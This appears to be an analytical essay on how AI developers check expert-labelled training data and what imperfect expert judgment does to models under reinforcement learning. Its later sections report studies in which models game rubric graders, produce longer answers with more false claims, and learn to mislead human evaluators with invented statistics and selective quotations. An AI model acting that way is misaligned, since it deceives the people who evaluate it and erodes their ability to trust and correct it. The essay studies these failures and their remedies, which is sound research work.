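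To test experts' knowledge, a vendor has to hide questions it already knows the answers to among their tasks. Suppose it wants to keep physicians who judge answers correctly 90% of the time and drop those who do so only 70% of the time. With ten hidden questions and a pass mark of eight, 93% of the better physicians pass, but so do 38% of the weaker ones. With 30 questions and a pass mark of 25, 93% of the better physicians still pass, but only 8% of the weaker ones do.

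The longer test of 30 hidden questions costs $270 per physician, at six minutes a question and $90 an hour. For rubrics that take ten hours each, 30 hidden tasks would cost $27,000. Hidden questions therefore suit quick judgments, and for longer work someone has to read what the expert wrote.

### Duplicate labels

Nvidia paid for several judgments of each comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues kept the three that were closest to each other, and discarded the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points or if anyone had said that neither answer was valid. They published comparisons that averaged out to a tie but didn't train reward models on them. This is direct evidence that a buyer paid to check whether annotators agreed and discarded work when they didn't, though Nvidia was making a public dataset that outsiders would inspect.

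Keeping the closest three judgments also makes the data look more reliable than it is. If five people each choose between two answers by flipping a coin, at least three of them will always match, so the three that were kept would agree perfectly. Nvidia's raters used finer scales, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

An earlier Nvidia dataset shows how much reported agreement can vary. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept the closest three of up to five ratings, and its vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with the others or whom it considered "untrusted". Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, reached 0.706 for helpfulness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used three to five people's ratings from the same dataset to work out which answer each person preferred, and got a kappa of 0.389. Some of the gap arises because the difference between two scores is noisier than either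 score. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0.706 would probably overestimate how often the raters preferred the same answer.

Chatbots create a new kind of shared mistake that duplicate labels can't catch, because two contractors who paste a question into the same chatbot will usually agree. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that software for detecting AI writing can't help with multiple-choice labels. They propose collecting the chatbots' own answers and measuring how far workers agree beyond what those answers would predict. Two physicians who both reject a chatbot's diagnosis and choose the same alternative show this extra agreement, probably because they noticed something in the case, while people who copied the chatbot don't. But honest experts may also show very little of it on questions that the chatbot answers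 well, and those questions become more common as models improve.

### Review layers

Vendors also pay people to review finished work. For *HelpSteer* (2023), Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation, in addition to automated checks. Nvidia still filtered out work that didn't meet its own criteria, leaving 37,120 samples. Mercor's job advertisement *Scenario Reviewer* offers $80 to $105 an hour to audit simulated workplaces and tasks that other contractors designed. That is close to or above Mercor's average rate, so the company seems to pay these reviewers at least as well as the people they check.

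Suppose 10 in every 100 tasks are faulty and each reviewer catches 60% of the faulty tasks they see. The first reviewer misses four, and the second misses between one and two of those. But if the first reviewer missed those four because only a cardiologist would spot the faults, a second reviewer who isn't a cardiologist will probably miss them too. The training data adviser seanzcai complains that vendors rely almost entirely on reviewers from outside the field. He also thinks vendors treat quality control as a job for operations staff, while their engineers build environments that bring in quick revenue.

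### Screen monitoring

Mercor tracks contractors' computers with a program called Insightful, which prompts them if they stop typing for a few minutes and can mark time as "unproductive". Mercor may deduct that time from their pay. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop contractors from using AI, which all the vendors forbid. The software should catch someone who bills for time away from the desk or leaves a chatbot open in another window, but it can't detect a chatbot used on a phone.

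Contractors can also turn Insightful off. Chris, a television producer in *You Could Be Next*, did so while he read instructions, because he had seen colleagues disappear after admitting that they had exceeded the target time. When he exceeded it himself, he turned the software off and finished the task unpaid. Mercor's records would therefore have understated how long his tasks took, and a manager who used such records to set the next target would set it too low.

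### The developer's own tests

Developers can test a task before they train on it. A founder told Barber and Denain that a task the model always fails may be impossible, so customers don't want it unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. This "blind solve" is one of the few common checks that directly test whether a reference answer is right. It can cost as much as an expert's first attempt.

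A cheaper check is whether the model ever succeeds. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a sound task has a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts will all fail about 27% of the time, so this rule rejects many good tasks along with the impossible ones. It can also let bad tasks through, since a model sometimes passes by exploiting a fault in the grader.

The most important test is whether training on the data improves the model. People across the industry described the same pattern to The Verge and New York Magazine. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from chemists. When enough tasks are ready, it takes a batch and pauses the job while it checks how they affect the model. It may then continue, change the instructions, end the project or move to another vendor. The pause suggests that developers care whether the data works.

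Some vendors run this test themselves before delivery. seanzcai recommends it as a way to reassure customers who doubt a vendor's human reviewers, and cites Mercor's work with the company Applied Compute as an example.

But a batch can pass this test even when part of it is wrong. Suppose clean data would raise a model's score from 50% to 55%, and the same batch with a fifth of its tasks spoiled would raise it to 54%. To detect that one-point difference reliably, a developer would need to test each version on its own set of about 39,000 questions. Using the same questions for both versions would reduce this number, but probably not to the few hundred in many professional benchmarks. A developer could easily be satisfied with the four-point gain and pay for the spoiled batch.

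The test also depends on what the developer measures. In Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), Chen described a frontier lab whose models got worse for 6 to 12 months without anyone knowing. His company sells evaluations, so he has a commercial interest in telling this story. If his account is accurate, even a frontier developer can fail for months to notice that its training has gone wrong.

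### Reported failures at Scale AI

The worst documented failure happened at Scale AI, in a programme called Bulba Experts that helped train Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises what Inc. magazine found in internal documents it obtained in 2025. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with what Scale called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models.

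Google's projects often called for advanced degrees, but a former manager said nobody verified them and there were no background checks "whatsoever". The manager said Scale once assigned 800 spammers to a single team. Many got paid, and some whom Scale had removed came back by using a VPN to disguise their location. Scale told supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect AI writing. Some guidelines barred or removed contractors from particular countries, which would have excluded honest workers there too.

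Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents do seem to be stronger evidence about what Scale received than about what Google received. But former workers said there weren't enough people to catch everything. Reviewers would also miss the most when spammers overran a team.

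Google kept working with Scale for more than a year after the period the documents cover. Scale's filters may have worked, Google may have rejected the bad work itself, or Google may have trained on bad data without noticing. Rejection records would show which of these happened, but neither company has published them.

Two months after Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, several people told TechCrunch's Zeff and Temkin (2025) that researchers in Meta's new AI unit considered Scale's data poor and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor (*Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI*). A Meta spokesperson disputed that there were quality problems, and Scale pointed to its original announcement of the deal.

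If the report is right, it is good evidence that buyers care about quality. Meta owned nearly half of Scale, which gave it a strong financial reason to send Scale more work, yet the researchers who used the data wanted other suppliers. But Meta had used Surge and Mercor before the deal, so the researchers may have preferred them partly out of familiarity.

OpenAI's reasons for leaving Scale are less clear. It left days after Meta's investment, but Fortune (2025) reported that it was already winding down its work with Scale, which supplied only a small fraction of its data. So fear of leaks doesn't fully explain the decision. OpenAI may have been unhappy with the quality of Scale's data, or it may have wanted different specialists.

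Scale has also defended its record more generally, saying in Business Insider's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO* that its data quality metrics were at record highs. That could be true and still be weak evidence of accuracy if the metrics include agreement between raters, which a vendor can raise by removing anyone who disagrees.

Buyers can be slow to act even when mistakes are easy to see. Dexterity, which makes warehouse robots, used Scale to label items in images. One of its founding engineers told The Information that the labels seemed almost AI-generated, but Dexterity took a couple of years to switch to another vendor. Anyone at the company could check a label by looking at the picture. A wrong criterion in a rubric for tax law would be much harder to notice.

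### Why buyers can't easily see quality

A developer hires physicians because its own staff can't reliably judge medical answers, so they can't judge the physicians' work by reading a sample either. seanzcai says this lets vendors pass off poor data as good "without much external audit scrutiny". He describes vendors that build an unrealistic test, sell data that raises scores on it, and make the test harder when a new model does well, so that buyers always seem to need more data. He offers to appraise data with his own private tests, so he benefits if buyers distrust their vendors.

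Secrecy makes it harder to compare contractors' work. Vendors forbid contractors to name the customer or describe a project in any detail, so a developer can't ask a contractor about work they did for a rival, and a contractor can't easily prove that their past work was good. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, says this secrecy keeps pay low. It also reduces the reward for careful work, since contractors can't build a reputation that lasts beyond one project.

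A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that vendors use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, resulting in "a large amount of useless bad environments." According to seanzcai, by January 2026 many top labs had responded to poor environments from newer vendors by buying raw records of professional work and building the training tasks themselves.

### Deadlines, pay and sudden endings

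Nearly everyone The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. Mercor pays by the hour, but its target times can work like a fixed price per task. At $90 an hour, a task with an eight-hour target pays $720, but only $315 if a manager cuts the target to three and a half hours. A contractor who still takes eight hours to do the task properly, and hides the extra time as Chris did, then earns about $39 an hour.

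One retail expert's target fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Her job was to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model would fail to build. She turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to word a request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human. Software that looks for AI writing might well have missed it.

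Her task may still have been useful for training if the model really failed it and her criteria were sound. But the customer was paying for tasks that reflect what retail staff need, and the difficult requests a chatbot generates may be nothing like that.

Models become harder to defeat as they improve, which slows down the people paid to defeat them. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one. A wrong reference answer also makes the model appear to fail, so contractors can mistake their own errors for success, and those facing a deadline have little incentive to check.

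Managers could prevent some errors by answering questions, but workers said they received contradictory instructions from people with little experience. One manager told a group that included experienced professionals to use their judgment, and included a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes. *I Work in Hollywood* reports that a 22-year-old recent graduate managed a project that scored a chatbot's replies to people in distress.

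When Mercor moved thousands of its video taggers to a new project in November 2025, their pay fell from $21 an hour to $16 for what one of them called the exact same job. Mercor had removed the support channels and there were no team leaders to ask, so people didn't know how to begin or whether to repeat their assessments. This wasn't expert work, but unclear instructions can lead many people to make the same mistake in any kind of labelling.

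Ending projects often also wastes what contractors have learned about each project's rules. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to Longreads. Mercor said it tries to give "as much notice as possible" when projects change. Its spokesperson told The Verge and New York Magazine that this is project work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That may be a fair description of the contract, but it doesn't address whether people working this way make more mistakes.

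Many of the pauses are acceptance tests, in which developers stop to see whether a batch helped. This is careful practice, but contractors lose income while they wait, and some rush to claim as many tasks as they can when work returns. Vendors could avoid some of this by paying experts a retainer between batches. But they rarely know which batch will be the last, so they would have to accept paying people for work that never arrives.

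### What the workers' accounts can show

Workers who agree to talk to a journalist may be unhappier than average, and most of those in the feature used pseudonyms. They also rarely see what happens to their work after they submit it, so a bad task they remember may never have reached a customer. But they know things that no one else does, such as how long a task really took. The retail expert had nothing to gain by admitting that she broke the rules. Employees of data vendors gave an account consistent with the workers', describing a constant battle to keep AI-written work out.

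These interviews can show that a failure happens, but not how often. A vendor could estimate the rate without asking anyone to confess by telling contractors to flip a coin in private, answer yes if it lands heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether they have used AI on a task. No single yes would incriminate anybody, because it could be due to the coin. If 60% answered yes, about 20% had probably used AI, because heads would account for 50 percentage points and the other 10 would come from the half who got tails.

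### How much buyers seem to care

A founder of a company that makes RL environments told Barber and Denain that revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. If customers accepted anything, the company could have sold more tasks. Another founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck", harder than finding experts. Both founders sell environments and would benefit from a reputation for high standards, but their accounts, together with Nvidia's discarded comparisons and the reports from Meta, make it hard to believe that buyers are indifferent to quality.

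Buyers clearly care about quality only up to a point. They place orders worth tens of millions of dollars with vendors that compete on speed and price, and the vendors pass that pressure on to the people whose careful work they sell. Most of the known checks are designed to catch fraud, idleness or batches that don't help. Relatively few test whether a particular answer is right, and those that do, such as blind solves and independent duplicate labels, cost more. So developers probably reject a lot of bad work but accept many plausible mistakes in batches that improve their models overall.

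Published rejection rates would help, but only alongside an audit of the work that developers accept:

| | Few errors in accepted work | Many errors in accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer rejects a lot** | Its checks work | It checks for the wrong things, or the vendor's work is very poor |
| **Developer rejects little** | The vendor's own checks work | Nobody is checking effectively |

An auditor could draw 500 accepted tasks at random and have two experts in the relevant field review each one independently. If 10% were faulty, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. If each review took two hours at $90 an hour, the experts would cost $180,000. The auditor could also slip 100 tasks with known faults into a delivery and count how many the developer sends back. If the developer returned 90 of them, that would be good evidence that its checks work, but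 if it returned only those containing gibberish, it would be checking mainly for spam.

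## What training against imperfect expert judgment does to a model

When a developer accepts a faulty task, its model trains on the fault. If such faults only slow the model's progress, it makes sense to buy large amounts of detailed judgment that nobody has fully checked. But a model may also learn to exploit the faults, and then more training makes its answers look better while they get worse. Experiments have produced both outcomes, and the kind of error seems to matter more than the number.

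### Why quality rises and then falls

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of the experts and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They trained a language model against each small reward model and scored the language models' answers with the large one.

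The true score rose at first and then fell. The turning point depended on how far training had moved the model from where it started, which the researchers measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Here q(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, p(y) is the probability that the trained model does, and the sum covers all possible answers. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and training raises A's share to 90%. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence can be much larger for long answers. If training made each word of a 300-word answer about 20% more probable, it would be around 55.

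With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that true reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α mostly sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how strongly later training erodes the gain. The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero, which is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The height of the peak is β times that value of d. The table uses invented values, with α at 0.6 throughout.

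| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward, β = 0.20 | True reward, β = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 (peak) | 1.77 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 1.37 | 1.86 (peak) |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 | 0.52 |

Reducing β by a tenth moves the peak 40% further out and makes it 26% higher. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α. More labels also raised the true score and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times didn't.

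More labels help because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. If the longer answers in its data were usually better, it will give higher scores to longer answers, and training will push the language model towards answers far longer than any the experts saw. Labels on a wider range of answers would include some that are too long, so training could go further before rewarding length made the answers worse.

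Gao and colleagues also show that simple random error can't cause the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. On average, the real part of any gain in score is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise in expert judgments varies as much as true quality does, half of each gain in score reflects a gain in quality. The model improves more slowly than its score does, but it keeps improving. True quality can fall only if the judgments contain errors the model can learn to exploit, such as credit for length.

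*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. But Gao and colleagues treated the large reward model as right by definition, so their design leaves out the possibility that experts share a mistake, which matters a great deal for expert data. If real physicians shared one, the same curve would describe their approval, and the benefit to patients might peak before their approval does.

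### What more labels can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the gain can't exceed a constant times

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is small, training stops before it has used everything in the labels. If K is much larger than log M, further training can't add anything and may do harm. They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model of 70 billion parameters. The best true score followed the predicted curve closely. It still did so, slightly less tightly, when random noise made 33.6% of the labels contradict the large model's ranking.

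Returns diminish fast under this formula. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the maximum gain by about 12%, and doubling the maximum gain at 10,000 would take ten quadrillion comparisons. The formula applies to adding comparisons on the same range of questions, so a developer whose comparisons in one field have stopped helping could still gain from new professions or new kinds of task.

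### Random errors in the reward

A grader's errors can also be random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted the rewards while training models to solve short programming problems, each with three tests. In their main experiment, they swapped passes and fails across a model's whole group of attempts at a problem with a fixed probability. They made this random choice again each time a problem came up, and evaluated the models with the correct tests.

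With correct rewards, the main model's score rose from 0.487 to about 0.890. It ended within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and two points below it with 30%. At 40%, it dropped sharply. These are averages over a few runs on 90 test problems, so the true loss at 20% could be as large as three points.

So much noise did so little harm because, as with wrong labels, the correct results still outweigh the reversed ones. With 20% of groups reversed, the average push keeps 0.8 − 0.2, or 60%, of its strength. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a more general rule for errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct. The signal shrinks to

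J = 1 − (share of wrong answers passed) − (share of right answers failed)

A grader that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones keeps 70% of the signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the share of signal kept to set the noise in a coding experiment with about 10,000 training problems.

Some random errors do more harm than others. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual test results, the model's best score was 0.854, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate. Individual errors can change which of the model's attempts looks best, and the training algorithm then amplifies the false difference. The comparison includes only two runs with individual errors, but it suggests that noise in fine distinctions does more harm than one would expect from the overall error rate.

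Results were less encouraging when a language model did the grading. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with correct tests. The smaller grader may simply have been less accurate, but a model's mistakes also depend on what the code looks like, which training can exploit. Plesner and colleagues work at or with the data vendor Handshake, which benefits if buyers believe that imperfect rewards are good enough. They say clearly that the random errors they introduced don't represent a grader's persistent blind spots.

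### Errors that training can exploit

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. People who build and buy RL environments told Barber and Denain that resistance to it was the most important sign of an environment's quality. In one of their examples, a model asked to fix a bug looks up a later version of the code, where a programmer has already fixed it. Reward hacking remained their top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

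Rubrics have a similar weakness. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak model, as the grader, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then used the same rubrics to check the credits the graders had awarded.

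With the weak grader, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. The share of the model's newly earned credits that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in medical training to 65% by the end. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

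The weak grader hadn't looked especially bad before training. It disagreed with the panel on 17% of the criteria for the untrained model's medical answers, a lower rate than the 20% of random errors that lowered the score of Plesner and colleagues' model by about a point. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but this is good evidence that a grader's error rate before training is a poor guide to how reliable it will be during training. The model learns which kinds of mistake the grader rewards and makes them more often.

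About a third of the false credits came from criteria with several parts, where the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. Another third came from the grader inferring things the answer never stated, and the rest came from accepting answers that matched a criterion's topic but not its precise claim. In the warfarin rubric, a grader might give three points for "monitor her clotting", even though the criterion asks for a test within three to five days. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

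*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, reports the same rise and fall with newer models. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. On hard HealthBench questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge on the same questions kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

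A frontier developer can probably afford a better grader than GPT-4o-mini, so these declines may be steeper than any in its own training. The damage may also spread beyond the tasks where it starts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes a 2025 finding from Anthropic that models which learned to hack rewards on coding tasks went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks.

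### What rubrics leave out

A model can meet every criterion in a rubric and still give a worse answer, so even a perfect grader wouldn't solve the whole problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this on the medical model trained with the strong grader. The three frontier judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

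Without rubrics, the judges scored the trained model about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. Its answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The likely reason is that 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to errors it should avoid. Other models generated these rubrics, but physicians' rubrics in HealthBench also favor what to include, with 76% of the weight, as does the warfarin rubric, with 14 of its 20 points. A physician can list the five facts a good answer needs, but not every false statement a model might add.

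These judges were also models, and no physicians compared the two sets of answers. Each setting had only one training run. Still, the same three models judged with and without the rubric, so a general bias toward one style can't easily explain why their preference reversed.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a model on rubrics written by people. When the rubrics covered everyday questions, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers scored by an AI judge, rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. After correcting for answer length, the win rate barely changed, going from 28.2% to 28.0%. Nearly all of the apparent gain may therefore have come from longer answers, although longer answers are sometimes better.

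The same study trained a model on rubrics written by experts in physics, chemistry, biology and maths. The model's win rate, as scored by an AI judge, rose from 31.9% to 51.8%, but its accuracy on GPQA's hardest science questions rose only from 34.7% to 36.2%, a gain of about three questions. Rubrics written by a language model raised the win rate less, to 46.4%, and GPQA accuracy slightly more, to 36.6%. The experts' rubrics made the answers look better to the judge, but this test is too small to show whether they made the model more accurate.

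### Training models to mislead people

Human evaluators can be misled as well. The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards meant to imitate human approval. They scored the answers with reward models trained on people's judgments. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with about two simple tests.

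People then judged the answers without knowing whether each one came from before or after training. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. After training, they supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Evaluators who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators weren't getting lazier.

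The evaluators had little time and mostly weren't specialists. Thirty-five people hired on the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per reading question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program. Specialists with as much time as GDPval's graders might have caught many of these errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability.

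In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious objection to the reading results. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which wasn't enough to work out the answer for about 87% of the questions. It therefore couldn't learn to be right, and could learn little except how to persuade.

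They repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain on the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

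So the 24-point increase is weak evidence about training in which the model and its judge both have the information they need, and better evidence about training in which neither does. A lawyer who hasn't seen the other side's documents and is scoring advice on a lawsuit that will settle is in much the same position as that reward model. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback, as in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

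### Remedies and how well they work

Researchers have tested several ways to limit the damage. The table gives their most useful measurements.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the peak instead of step 600 | Score on science questions (Yang and colleagues) | About 46% | 67.5% |
| Ignoring a random half of each rubric at every step | Average late score on science questions (Yang and colleagues) | 50.4% | 57.4% |
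| The same | Average late score on hard HealthBench questions (Yang and colleagues) | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Adding new criteria during training | Win rate on expert tasks (Rezaei and colleagues) | 51.8% | 56.5% or 61.0%, in two versions |
| Adding one fixed list of general criteria | The same | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| Using a stronger grader | Change in overall medical quality, seven-point scale (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*) | −2.26 | −0.95 |

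Stopping early gives the largest gain, but the developer can't tell when to stop from the training score, which keeps rising long after answer quality peaks. Yang and colleagues found the peak with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much per word as the weak one. This is affordable because the stronger judge scores answers only occasionally. A developer could likewise train on cheap, imperfect judgments and spend most of its budget for reliability on a small set of very careful ones, used only to decide when to stop training.

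*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a signal that needs no judge. It compares the model's answers when it is shown the rubric with its answers when it isn't. As the model learns the rubric, the two kinds of answer become more alike, and when they stop converging, training has probably stopped helping. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It can't detect flaws in the rubric, since both kinds of answer depend on it.

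In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model worked only as a form of early stopping. It didn't improve the true score a model reached at a given distance from the starting model.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick works every time. This slowed the decline but raised the peak on HealthBench only from 31.2% to 31.5%. It therefore helps mainly developers that can't find the peak, who may gain several points.

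Rewriting the rubric during training deals with tricks as they appear. At each step in Rezaei and colleagues' method, a language model compares the current model's answers with those of an earlier version, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new criteria. One such criterion rewarded answers that avoid listing too much. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. When corrected for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so the real improvement may be much smaller than the uncorrected one.

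A developer can also repair rubrics before training starts. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the first rubrics for scientific writing ranked a model's text above human experts' text, partly because they worked as long checklists of content. A program rewrote the guidance behind the rubrics and tested the results over several rounds. By the fourth round, the rubrics ranked the experts' text higher. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs defects before training, and presents this as a supplement to later safeguards.

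Penalties for known tricks have had mixed results. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, using a small set of expert-written examples to produce rubrics at scale. They also added criteria against gaming and trained a special grader. The model's score rose by 6.7 percentage points on a test whose prompts and rubrics came from Surge's experts, but that gain reflects the whole method, not the added criteria alone. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, penalising length alone did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

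Combining graders, like combining human raters, helps only when they make different mistakes. The weak and strong graders at Scale AI failed in similar ways, which suggests that combining graders would help little, at least when all of them are language models.

AI critics, which point out possible errors to a human judge, are promising but poorly tested for this purpose. Wen and colleagues list critiques, debates and automatically written tests as ways to help evaluators, but say that most studies of these methods didn't use the subtle, persuasive errors that training produces. A critic that finds ordinary bugs might miss a fabricated quotation. Rezaei and colleagues' comparison step, a kind of critic, worked better with two answers than with one. With one answer, the AlpacaEval win rate was only 48.1%.

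### Which expert errors would grow

Random errors mostly add to the cost of training, though they do more harm to fine distinctions between similar answers.

Only some of the errors that experts share do more damage as training continues. If every physician has an outdated belief about one rare drug, the model will learn it and give bad advice about that drug, but it can't use the mistake to score better on other questions. A shared preference for thorough-looking answers is much more dangerous because looking thorough raises the score on almost every question, and the model can discover this by accident. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this distinction by planting known biases in an AI grader and comparing how easily a model discovers and exploits them.

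Nobody has published a similar test of real experts' mistakes. The closest studies use large reward models as the experts, rubrics generated by other models, or evaluators with a few minutes per answer. A developer could run a better one with 2,000 professional tasks and their rubrics, by training the same model in four ways:

1. On the experts' rubrics as delivered.
2. On the same rubrics after a second expert has corrected them.
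3. On the corrected rubrics, with random errors added until they are as inaccurate as the originals.
4. On a pass or fail version that catches only serious errors.

All four runs would use the same strong grader and continue well past the point where training normally stops. At five stages, other experts would compare the model's answers with those it gave before training. They would have no strict time limit and wouldn't see the rubrics.

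If the original rubrics did about as well as those with random errors, the experts' mistakes would be mostly harmless noise. If quality peaked earlier and fell further with the originals than with the random errors, the model would be exploiting mistakes that the experts share. If quality also fell with the corrected rubrics, that would suggest a problem with the grader or with things the rubrics leave out. And if the pass-or-fail version produced a better model than the original rubrics, the developer would have paid for fine detail that made its model worse.

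The evaluation would take 12,000 judgments, with two experts judging each of 300 answers from each run at each stage. At half an hour per judgment and $90 an hour for the expert, with the vendor keeping its usual third of the price, the judgments would cost $810,000. Correcting the rubrics, at two hours each, would add $540,000. For a developer that used rubrics it had already bought, all the expert work would cost about $1.35 million, or 0.07% of a $2 billion data budget.
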